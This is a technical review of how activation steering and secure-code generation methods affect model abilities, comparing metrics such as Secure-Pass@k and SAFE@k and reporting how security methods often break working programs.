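The 16-point loss under target projection came from altering neutral text. On this model, the tokens of ordinary exam questions lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the method altered text that wasn't dishonest. If the boundary were at 0 and the target position at 10 (both numbers are invented), target projection would move a neutral token at −0.1 by 10.1 and a clearly dishonest one at −1 by 11, almost the same distance. Mirror projection with α = 4, the strength used in the study, would move them by 0.8 and 8.

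The strength of the steering also matters. The target position in the honesty experiment was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. Fixed addition used four times the average gap between honest and dishonest responses, while Li and colleagues used at most 1.5 times the average difference between their contrasting examples. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed. Even with target projection, Qwen3.6-27B kept its abilities under honesty steering.

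Target and mirror projection had nearly the same coherence, 87 and 89, but mirror projection scored 13 points higher on MMLU. A researcher who measured only coherence would have missed most of the difference in damage. But mirror projection restored less honesty, so part of its advantage may come from steering less. A fairer comparison would tune both methods to the same honesty score before running MMLU.

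### Damage that an exam can miss

An intervention may do damage only where the target behavior appears, so ability tests on separate prompts can miss it. For example, a vector that pushes programs toward Seaborn might break the charts without affecting answers to history questions. This is a particular problem for selective methods. Under compassion steering, mirror projection left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged at 82.1%, but few exam questions call for compassion or coldness, so the method may hardly have acted on them. The score supports leaving the method on during ordinary use, but it doesn't show how well the model reasons when the steering is active.

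Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that builds up over a long output. SteerScope scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model writes nothing. Suppose steering adds a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token. A one-token answer would then fail 0.2% of the time, but a 300-token program would fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰).

Real errors aren't independent in this way, but Herbster and colleagues did find that damage grew with conversation length. Under fixed addition toward compassion, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% over a conversation. The corresponding loss on MMLU was about 7 points, and a developer could not have inferred the repetition from that score.

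In SteerScope's composite, gains in one ability can also cancel losses in another, just as repaired programs can hide broken ones in an overall pass rate. If MATH accuracy fell by 30 points while three other metrics each improved by a tenth of their range, the composite would be zero. SteerScope also reports each metric separately, and the metrics ranked the methods differently, particularly on the 2B model. For a developer who needs working arithmetic, the MATH results are more useful than the composite.

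### Forecasting side effects

Exams can reveal damage only after someone has built and applied the steering vector, and only in the abilities they cover. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* whether researchers could predict side effects beforehand. They defined 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, concision and refusing harmful requests, and obtained working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them on each of three models. They applied each vector at five strengths, all weak enough to avoid garbled text. An LLM judge then scored about 128,000 outputs per model, rating each output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

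Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. For instance, steering toward initiative also tends to produce longer explanations.

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best measure they tried. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often depend on which behavior is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When steering each behavior in a pair significantly affected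 the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. It starts with the steering vector vᵢ for behavior i and estimates how the change will look a few layers later, using a matrix W fitted to ordinary activations. A separate linear probe rⱼ recognizes behavior j at that later layer. The predicted side effect is the dot product

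M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive value predicts more of behavior j, and a negative value predicts less. Swapping i and j changes the formula, so the forecast can handle asymmetric effects. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. The largest effects could be identified more accurately just by knowing which behaviors steering easily disturbs in general.

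Such a forecast could help a team decide which side effects to test first, but it can't replace an ability test. One prompt in the study is a request to repair a function that should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The judge could rate the reply highly for depth of explanation even if the function still crashed. The judge's scores are also uncertain. A second model's scores agreed closely with them, but blind human ratings matched their ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviors.

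### Steering with less collateral damage

Other researchers try to build the protection into the steering method. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat steering as an optimization problem. Their method, COAST, looks for a new activation x that has the same length as the original activation h and points toward the target direction to a required degree. Many activations meet both conditions. COAST searches for the one with the smallest value of

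(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on reference text. It makes changes expensive along directions that the model uses heavily. For example, suppose activations have an average squared value of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another. A shift of 0.3 costs 0.3² × 4 = 0.36 along the first, but only 0.0225 along the second. If all directions cost the same, COAST reduces to a simpler method called Slerp, which rotates the activation straight toward the target.

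Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with six ability tests of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition. But averaged over all steering strengths and all six tests, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of Slerp's on every model. Much of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which both COAST and Slerp do, and little from the matrix Σ.

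COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp on grade-school math problems for all four models. These problems take several steps of reasoning, so the gain would be useful if it holds up, but 100 questions are too few to be confident about gaps of this size. COAST slowed generation by only 0.9% to 4.0% compared with the unsteered model.

To further support their cost formula, the researchers report that its value and accuracy had correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests for one model. But their data points include the same methods at different strengths. Stronger steering raises the formula's value and usually lowers accuracy, so many other measures of how far an activation has moved would probably correlate with accuracy too.

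A method that preserves the activation's length isn't necessarily useful either. In SteerScope, another rotation method, Spherical Steering, caused only small losses of relevance and fluency on text concepts with the 9B model. But it also raised concept expression by just 0.03 points, so the steering was too weak to do much damage.

The choice of reference text determines which abilities COAST protects. If Σ is computed from general prose that contains little code, COAST may underestimate the harm of disturbing directions that matter mainly for programming. Nguyen and colleagues note that a developer can compute Σ from text in the relevant domain instead. For a coding model that would mean code, but none of their six ability tests involves programming.

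## Secure-code methods tested for security and function on the same program

Ability tests on separate prompts can miss damage that appears only when the model shows the target behavior. Researchers who try to make models write safer code can avoid this problem by checking the same program for both security and function. Both checks are needed because a program can easily be made secure by deleting the code that performs its task.

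Consider a web tool that checks whether a server is online. The user types an address, and the program passes it to the operating system's `ping` command. Here are three ways to write it in Python:

```python
def check(address):        # works, but insecure
    return os.system("ping -c 1 " + address)

def check(address):        # works, and blocks the attack
    return subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", address]).returncode

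def check(address):        # blocks the attack, but does nothing
    pass
```

In the first version, an attacker can type an address, a semicolon and a second command, and the server will also run the second command. This attack is called command injection. The second version passes the address as a single argument, so the system never reads it as a command. The third version is equally safe from the attack but useless. A static analyzer, which scans source code for dangerous patterns without running it, would find no command injection in it.

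In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave a similar ping task to a model trained with SVEN, a method for making generated code safer, and the model wrote only comments.

### Secure-Pass@k and SAFE@k

SVEN's developers used a security rate that doesn't measure whether programs work correctly. They removed duplicates and programs that don't compile, then calculated the share of the remaining programs that were secure. Removing duplicates can also distort the result. Fu and colleagues point out that a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once scores 50%, although only one of its ten outputs is secure.

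Their replacement, Secure-Pass@k, uses the pass@k formula but counts only programs that pass every unit test and have no detected vulnerability. If sp of n programs meet both conditions,

Secure-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − sp, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model writes 10 programs, of which 4 pass their tests and 2 of those 4 are also secure. Secure-Pass@1 is the share of programs that both pass their tests and are secure, which here is 2/10, or 0.2. Secure-Pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

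Secure-Pass@k gives no credit to a secure program that fails a single test, even if a developer could fix it in a minute. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, therefore proposed a more lenient score:

SAFE@k = (1/k) Σ secureᵢ · (e^pᵢ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secureᵢ is 1 if program i has no detected vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the share of unit tests that it passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes all its tests, (e^0.5 − 1)/(e − 1), or 0.38, if it passes half of them, and 0.13 if it passes a fifth. An insecure program scores 0 however many tests it passes. Dai, Xu and Tao explain in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026) that they use the exponential to give much lower scores to programs that pass very few tests.

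The two measures also use k differently. Secure-Pass@k measures whether at least one of k programs succeeds, while SAFE@k averages the scores of k programs, so extra attempts don't automatically raise SAFE@k.

SAFE@k can measure partial progress, but a program that passes half its tests may still be useless. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use the strict joint measure for their main results and a version of SAFE@1 only as a secondary check.

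### Security scores that rise while working code disappears

On CodeGen-2.7B, an early coding model, SVEN's gain on the joint measure was about a sixth of its gain on the old security rate. SVEN raised the old rate by 18.3 percentage points, to 71.9%, but raised Secure-Pass@1, the joint measure, by only 3.1 points, to 29.1%. The share of programs passing their tests fell by 6.9 points.

Dai and colleagues extended this kind of check to four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune a model on examples of secure and vulnerable code. CodeGuard+, the constrained decoding method from Fu and colleagues, requires or blocks chosen phrases while the model writes. For example, it can require `snprintf`, which limits how much text a program writes to memory, instead of the riskier `sprintf`. PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities in the resulting code.

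The researchers used two sets of Python tasks, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201 tasks). They ran unit tests on each program and scanned it with three static analyzers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. For the joint scores, a program counted as secure only if no analyzer raised an alert.

PromSec's results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | With PromSec | Relative change |
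|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit's security score | 0.754 | 0.847 | +12% |
| Pass@1 | 0.508 | 0.317 | −38% |
| Secure-Pass@1 | 0.322 | 0.245 | −24% |
| SAFE@1 | 0.445 | 0.381 | −14% |

The relative changes are calculated from the paper's results table. Its text gives a 28% fall in SAFE@1, which doesn't match the table.

GPT-3.5-Turbo alone wrote about 579 programs that worked, of which 367 were also secure. With PromSec, it wrote 361 that worked, of which 279 were secure. The share of working programs that were secure therefore rose from 63% to 77%, even though there were 88 fewer programs that were both working and secure. Fu and colleagues define a measure of this kind alongside Secure-Pass@k. It is useful for judging the security of the code that still works, but it can improve when a method breaks working programs.

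Results for the other models were mixed but mostly negative. On BigCodeBench, PromSec cut both joint scores by more than half for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, but lowered GPT-4o's Secure-Pass@1 only from 0.377 to 0.356. CodeGuard+ raised the joint scores for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints using the vulnerabilities that scanners had found in each unmodified model's code. On SecCodePLT+, nearly every method failed to improve the joint scores. Even GPT-4o with no method applied solved fewer than 9% of those tasks, so there was little working code for the methods to affect.

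### What happened to the broken programs

Dai and colleagues inspected DeepSeek-Coder's output on BigCodeBench to find out why programs had stopped working. Without any security method, the model wrote 146 working programs that at least one scanner flagged. For each method, the table covers those of the 146 that became "secure" but stopped working.

| Method | Newly broken, out of 146 | Code removed | Nonsense or off-task | Vulnerability still there, but missed | Other |
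|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 (75%) | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 (68%) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 (92%) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

One of these tasks was to write a program that creates a set of files containing random numbers. DeepSeek-Coder's original program passed all its tests, but it built a folder path from unchecked outside input, so an attacker could have reached other folders. With CodeGuard+, the model kept only the import statements and the first line of the function, so the new program created no files and therefore contained no unsafe path.

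Removing dangerous code can't account for all the damage, because the methods also broke many working programs in which the scanners had found no vulnerabilities. SVEN broke at least 59% of DeepSeek-Coder's programs in this group, and PromSec at least 70%. These losses are harder to justify than those among the insecure programs, and the manual inspection doesn't explain them because it covered only programs that had been insecure.

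The methods also sometimes introduced vulnerabilities. When asked for a program to copy a spreadsheet and read the copy, Qwen2.5-Coder originally wrote a safe one that used a data library. With CodeGuard+, it wrote a program that inserted the file names into a system command instead, which allowed command injection.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found a similar gap between scanner scores and joint scores on another benchmark. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but 60% of the programs failed to run correctly, and only 13.3% passed unit tests that covered both function and security. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's programs as secure, but only 5.8% passed the joint tests. The comparison doesn't include the models without the security methods, so it shows that the scanner scores were far too high, but not how many of the failures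 the methods caused.

These studies mostly used small models or models released before 2025, and a stronger model might repair the dangerous line instead of deleting it. Among the stronger systems tested in *SecureVibeBench* (2026), the best coding agent produced code that was both correct and secure on only 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks in large projects. But the benchmark tests the agents without a security method, so it can't show whether such a method would break their code.

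### An alert that cut servers off from the network

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (November 2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested several ways of giving a model the alerts from a static analyzer. In one of their benchmarks, BaxBench, the model writes web applications, and security is measured by attacking the running server. They ran 84 Python tasks three times each with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

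One existing method, FDSP, shows the model the analyzer's report, asks it for possible fixes and then has it repair the program with each of them. FDSP cut the share of applications that the attacks compromised from 32.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of working applications from 65.9% to 2.4%, a loss that attack tests alone would not have shown. The share that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 38.9% to 2.4%.

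Most of the applications failed because FDSP changed the network address on which the server listened. BaxBench tasks require 0.0.0.0, which makes a server accept connections from every network it is attached to. Each application runs in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and both the functional tests and the attacks connect from outside it. Analyzers warn about 0.0.0.0 because it can expose a private program to strangers, and the usual fix is a loopback address such as 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from inside the same environment. After that change, neither the tests nor the attacks can connect, so the application fails every functional test that needs a connection and appears to resist every attack.

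Lunghi and colleagues ran into the same problem with a strategy of their own, which they named Steering. Despite its name, it does not touch the model's activations. It works on the text that the model reads and writes:

1. An analyzer called Semgrep checks the program each time the model completes a line.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
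3. The system adds the alert to the end of the prompt, with a recommended fix.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. If the same alert comes back, it starts again from the beginning.

The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The three models still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the network alert interrupted them and the original application had worked. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this strategy reduced successful attacks from 32.1% to 22.2%, but also reduced working applications to 48.0% and the joint success rate to 28.6%.

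Lunghi and colleagues call this behavior overcompliance. They contrast it with that of human developers, who tend to ignore false alarms and leave the code unchanged. Because the models failed to make an exception even when prompted to, the researchers recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the task before they reach the model.

### When guidance helps

The same strategies did much better on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag their solutions. An LLM judged both function and security on RiskyPy, so these scores are less direct evidence than the results of BaxBench's tests and attacks. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on both benchmarks. Self-Refine has the model criticize and revise its own code without an analyzer. Comment, the researchers' other new strategy, inserts the alert into the code as a comment.

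| Strategy | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: attacked successfully | BaxBench: works and secure | RiskyPy: works | RiskyPy: secure | RiskyPy: works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 65.9% | 32.1% | 38.9% | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| Steering (through the prompt) | 48.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Comment | 68.3% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% |
| FDSP | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
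| Self-Refine | 65.1% | 31.3% | 37.7% | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% |

FDSP had the worst joint result on BaxBench and the best on RiskyPy. The prompt-based Steering raised the joint success rate on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%, a statistically significant gain, but the share of working programs fell by 14 percentage points. It therefore helped teams that would reject any insecure program, but left fewer working programs for teams that could run insecure ones safely, for example on a computer with no network connection.

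Self-Refine came within a point of Steering on RiskyPy, so having the model reconsider its code, with or without an analyzer, may account for much of the gain. But Steering generated only 1.7 times as many tokens as the unguided model, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine.

The benefit of guidance depended first on what the analyzer could detect. On SecEvalPlus, the study's third benchmark, analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so fixing every flagged program would still have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unchanged. No strategy significantly improved the joint success rate there. The alert also had to be compatible with the task, and the network alert was not.

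The model also had to be able to carry out the fix. Some fixes only replace one component with another. For example, when Semgrep flagged Python's standard XML parser, the model could switch to a safer parser with nearly the same interface. In 99 such cases, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 30 and broke 2, while the older Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 and broke 6.

Other fixes require rewriting the program. For example, a calculator built with Python's `eval` function is quick to write but dangerous, because `eval` runs any text as code. Removing it means writing new code to interpret the formulas. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because Qwen2.5-72B did little better overall than a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. No strategy significantly raised the joint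 success rate of either Qwen model on any of the three benchmarks.

These counts of broken programs are too low, because Lunghi and colleagues classify a case as "did nothing" whenever the original program was already secure, even if the new program no longer works. Over the three BaxBench runs, Steering reduced DeepSeek's working applications from 166 to about 121, a net loss of 45, but the analysis of individual alerts lists only 32 broken cases for that model on all three benchmarks combined. The overall rates in the table above better reflect how much functionality was lost.

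### Giving the model tests, instructions or several attempts

Security tests can guide a model more precisely than alerts because they run the program. An alert only identifies a pattern, while a set of tests can also show what the program must still do. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen and DeepSeek models some of each task's functional and security tests and kept others hidden for scoring. Showing the tests before the model wrote any code raised the joint success rate by an average of 19.3 points, with gains in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and losses in two.

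In a separate comparison, the researchers let models revise code that had failed a visible test. Each revision started from the same program that served as the unrevised version, so they could count repairs and breakages directly. With short, prioritized failure reports, the models repaired 80 programs and broke none. With the full error logs, they repaired 83 and broke 3.

The design helps explain why so little broke. It left programs unchanged if they passed every visible test, so the revisions concentrated on code with a known fault. PromSec and SVEN had no such protection for working programs. But some of the programs this design left unchanged failed the hidden tests.

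Simple instructions can also work, but the evidence conflicts. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a prompt asking for secure code raised the joint success rate without materially changing function. A method that added retrieved security advice to the prompt lost much of its security gain because fewer programs worked, possibly because the extra text distracted the model from the task. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), general security guidelines often led to code that failed to compile, and they didn't reliably prevent vulnerabilities. That benchmark uses real software projects, where new code has to fit many existing files, so a change meant to improve security may have more ways to fail.

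Another option is to have the model write several candidates and keep the best. *SecCodePRM* (2026) does this with a separate model that scores code for security as it is written. On a benchmark that tests both properties, it reports gains of about 11% in function and 13% in the joint measure. It attributes the gains to the filter removing buggy code along with insecure code. Security and function therefore don't have to trade off, at least when a method can choose among candidates the model could already write.

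### What carries over to activation steering

We can't use the breakage rates above to predict what activation steering will do, because none of these methods adds a steering vector to a model's activations. Overcompliance in particular may not occur with steering. In the BaxBench experiments, the models read a specific warning and acted on it in the wrong place, but a steering vector contains no written warning to misapply.

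Basic activation steering adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the current line does anything dangerous. This makes it closer to SVEN, which pushes the model toward secure code in general, than to the strategy that Lunghi and colleagues call Steering. SVEN broke more than half of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that needed no fix, so researchers who steer a model toward security should report breakage separately for programs that were already secure and programs that were not.

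When a dangerous line is missing, a scanner doesn't show whether the model found a safe alternative or stopped writing. This is true whether a prompt or a steering vector caused the change. A researcher who used Bandit's score to choose between GPT-3.5-Turbo alone and GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromSec would choose PromSec and lose 24% of the programs that were both working and secure. Choosing a steering strength by a scanner's score alone carries the same risk.

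A joint score guards against this mistake. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses Secure-Pass@k (which it calls sec-pass@k) as its main measure of the effect of task vectors, which change a model's weights instead of its activations.

Several research groups have steered activations toward secure code. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) steer with the usual difference in averages, between a model's activations on secure code and those on insecure code. They warn that this may also change other properties, so researchers need to measure whether the steered code still parses and works. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) treats correctness as part of the goal. DuoSteer, which *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes among related methods, steers with separate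 directions for safety and correctness.

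## Activation steering of code, checked for correctness

Several research groups have steered coding models and then checked whether the resulting programs worked. Some steer toward correctness, to turn failing programs into working ones. Others steer toward security and measure how this affects whether the programs work. The results range from a net loss of working programs to a near-perfect score on one kind of task.

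### A direction that broke more programs than it repaired

Tahimic and Cheng looked for a correctness direction in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with three tests each. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder. They compared how often each feature was active before correct and incorrect programs, and chose one that was active 22 percentage points more often before correct ones. They then steered the model by adding that feature's direction to the activations.

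They set the steering strength to 29 because that value repaired the most failing programs, without considering how many working programs it broke. On the test problems, steering repaired 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones.

Tahimic and Cheng report only rates. These are consistent with a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 before steering. The table was reconstructed assuming those totals.

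| Problems (reconstructed counts) | Pass after steering | Fail after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before steering | 99 | 17 | 116 |
| Failed before steering | 11 | 261 | 272 |
| Total | 110 | 278 | 388 |

Accuracy would have fallen from 29.9% to 28.4%. Some repairs were real improvements. For example, a function meant to count how often each character occurs in a string returned zero for every character before steering, but counted them afterward.

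The researchers also erased the direction from the model's weights. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, often leaving only comments or an empty output. Erasing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. The model therefore depends on this direction to write code, but adding more of it won't necessarily improve the code. Erasing the unrelated feature also repaired 5.5% of the failing programs, compared with 4% for steering, so the steering repairs may not require a direction that has anything to do with correctness.

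### The break-even point

Whether steering helps overall depends on how many programs were right to begin with. Let p be that share, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate. After steering, the share of working programs is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

This is higher than p only if the repairs, (1 − p)r, outnumber the breakages, pb. Rearranging gives

p < r / (r + b) = 4.04 / (4.04 + 14.66) ≈ 21.6%

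With these rates, constant steering lowers accuracy for any model that already solves more than about 21.6% of its tasks. Gemma solved 29.9%.

Steering is less able to produce a net gain in correct programs as models improve, because they have fewer failing programs to repair and more working ones to break. For a model that solves 90% of its tasks, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the breakage rate. With a 4.04% repair rate, steering would have to break fewer than 0.45% of the working programs.

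The two rates can also differ between models. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved 38.4% of the problems, and the same steering repaired 2.93% of its failures, which is consistent with 7 of 239. Steering would therefore reduce the number of problems solved if it broke more than 7 of the 149 working programs, or 4.7%.

### Steering only when an error is likely

Tahimic and Cheng propose selective steering as a remedy but do not test it. The system would steer only when another feature, used as an alarm, predicted a wrong program. They call this alarm reliable because its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.821. Its precision is 0.703, meaning that 70.3% of the programs it flags are wrong, and its recall is 0.985, meaning that it flags 98.5% of wrong programs.

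About 70% of the programs were wrong, which makes those figures less impressive. They are consistent with an alarm that flags 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 that work. Flagging every program would score 0.824, slightly better than the alarm. Selective steering with this threshold would leave only three working programs unsteered, so it would be almost the same as constant steering.

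Steering broke 17 programs for every 11 it repaired, so selective steering would help here only if the alarm flagged working programs less than 65% as often as failing ones. This assumes that steering repairs and breaks flagged programs at the same rates as unflagged ones. A stricter threshold might bring the ratio below 65%, but the alarm would then miss more of the failing programs. There isn't much room for improvement, because the alarm ranks a failing program as more suspicious than a working one only about 60% of the time.

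If tests are available, a developer doesn't need the alarm and could test the unsteered program first, then steer only if it fails. This would keep all 116 working programs and add the 11 repaired ones, for an accuracy of 32.7%. But a second unsteered attempt, sampled at random, might repair as many.

### Mixed results from other correctness directions

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports a much more favorable result for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, adding a correctness direction raised pass@1 by as much as 15.6% for the 1.5B model and 11.0% for the 7B model. Subtracting the same direction lowered it by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. These are net changes, so we don't know how often steering broke code that was previously correct.

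Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found no dependable gain from steering DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model that starts with masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The usual difference in average activations, taken between passing and failing programs, gave a direction that was good at identifying correct code. Given a passing and a failing attempt at the same problem, it ranked the passing one higher about 84% of the time, though on only 19 problems.

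Steering with such a direction made the code worse. Pass@1 was 0.433 without steering, 0.388 with steering toward passing programs and 0.298 with steering toward failing ones. Steering with ten random directions of the same size gave an average of 0.429, so the damage wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered toward passing programs and 5 when steered toward failing ones. These results show no benefit from steering toward passing programs, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small one.

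Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single pass-or-fail direction is too coarse. One failing program may need `<` changed to `<=`, another an update added inside a loop, and a third a different algorithm. Averaging over failing programs can capture what they have in common without identifying any particular fix.

Results from a narrower task support this explanation. Lucchetti and Guha steered type predictions, which all involve the same small decision, and their repair rates were far higher than Tahimic and Cheng's. *Many Repairs, One Direction* provides more direct evidence from cryptographic code. It compared the activation changes that correspond to fixing ten kinds of mistake, such as a broken hash function or a predictable key, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Fixes for the same mistake in different programming languages had an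 average similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, while fixes for different mistakes in the same language averaged only about 0.1. Ordinary bugs are probably at least as varied as these cryptographic mistakes.

Even so, one shared direction per model raised the rate of secure cryptographic choices by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The Qwen2.5-Coder gains also came from a single direction, so coarseness can't fully explain DiffuCoder's failure. The studies use different models and steering procedures, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

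### Steering toward correct hardware code

Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *CASS-RTL*, steered models that write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a digital circuit moves and changes data on each clock cycle. They steered individual attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare each head's attention on a correct and an incorrect design for the same task. Subtract the difference that appears between two correct designs, which reflects mere style.
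2. Keep the heads with the highest scores and join their outputs into one long vector, X.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which X varies most.
4. During generation, move X part of the way toward the average for correct designs, but only along those directions.

The last step is

X′ = X + α(μ − X_proj)

where X_proj is the part of X that lies along the chosen directions and μ is the same part of the average correct vector. With α = 0.3, the strength in the study, the method covers 30% of the remaining distance. It therefore changes the activation less when it is already close to the target, whereas ordinary vector addition always makes the same change.

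Akyash and colleagues checked the resulting circuits by simulation on two benchmarks. They also tested inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that adds one fixed direction to each chosen attention head.

| Pass@1 | No steering | ITI | CASS-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, VerilogEval | 18.2% | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| QwenCoder 14B, VerilogEval | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, CVDP | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
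| QwenCoder 14B, CVDP | 10.2% | 12.8% | 16.6% |

The paper gives no repair or breakage rates, but the VerilogEval results imply a minimum repair rate. QwenCoder failed 62.9% of its attempts before steering, and steering raised its pass rate by 11.6 points. Even if steering broke nothing, it must have repaired at least 18% of the failures, over four times the rate in Tahimic and Cheng's study. The CVDP gains come from very few problems. The percentages fit a set of 78, which would mean QwenCoder went from solving 8 to 13.

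Akyash and colleagues also report that steering raised the model's raw scores, called logits, for the tokens of a reference solution. This adds little to the simulation results, because a token can gain a higher logit without becoming more likely if other tokens' logits rise too. Even a higher probability doesn't guarantee working code. When Miglani and colleagues optimized a direction to make reference tokens more probable, DiffuCoder solved 5 of 30 tasks instead of 15, and the number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 9.

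### DuoSteer: separate directions for safety and correctness

Yan and Yao also steered attention heads in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, but their main target was security. They studied five weaknesses in Python code, identified by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software flaws. For example, CWE-094 is code injection, where an attacker's input runs as code, and CWE-502 is unsafe deserialization, where rebuilding objects from untrusted data can also run an attacker's code.

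They chose the heads by knockout. For each pair of safe and vulnerable programs, they measured the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each program. The model's preference for safety is the safe program's value minus the vulnerable program's. They then set one head's output to zero and measured the preference again. For example, if the values are −0.50 for the safe program and −0.60 for the vulnerable one, the preference is 0.10. If removing a head changes the values to −0.58 and −0.60, the preference falls to 0.02, so that head normally promotes safe code.

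Yan and Yao found that an attention head can carry information about code safety without having much influence on it. They ranked heads by how well a simple classifier could tell safe from vulnerable code using each head's output, then ranked the top 256 again by the effect of knocking each one out. The two rankings had almost no correlation. Steering the heads with the largest knockout effects generally reduced vulnerabilities more than steering the heads with the best classifier results.

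But steering those heads toward safety often made programs less correct. On CWE-094, it cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8% (from 13 to 5 of 51). Yan and Yao think the safety direction also disturbs nearby components that the model needs to write correct code. The training examples may have contributed too, because an analyzer had labeled them safe or vulnerable and the safe ones didn't have to work. Yan and Yao write that too few of the safe programs were correct to derive a reliable correctness direction. Steering toward those examples could therefore also steer the model toward code that does less.

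Their solution, DuoSteer, adds a second direction. They used safety steering to produce more safe programs, then paired safe programs that worked with safe programs that didn't, about 400 pairs for each weakness. Since both programs in a pair are safe, the difference between them mainly reflects correctness. They then chose a separate set of heads for this direction, again by knockout. For a head with output z, the full change is

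z′ = z + α_s v_s/σ + α_c v_c/σ

where v_s is the safety direction, v_c is the correctness direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output. Each term applies only at the heads chosen for it, and each has its own strength.

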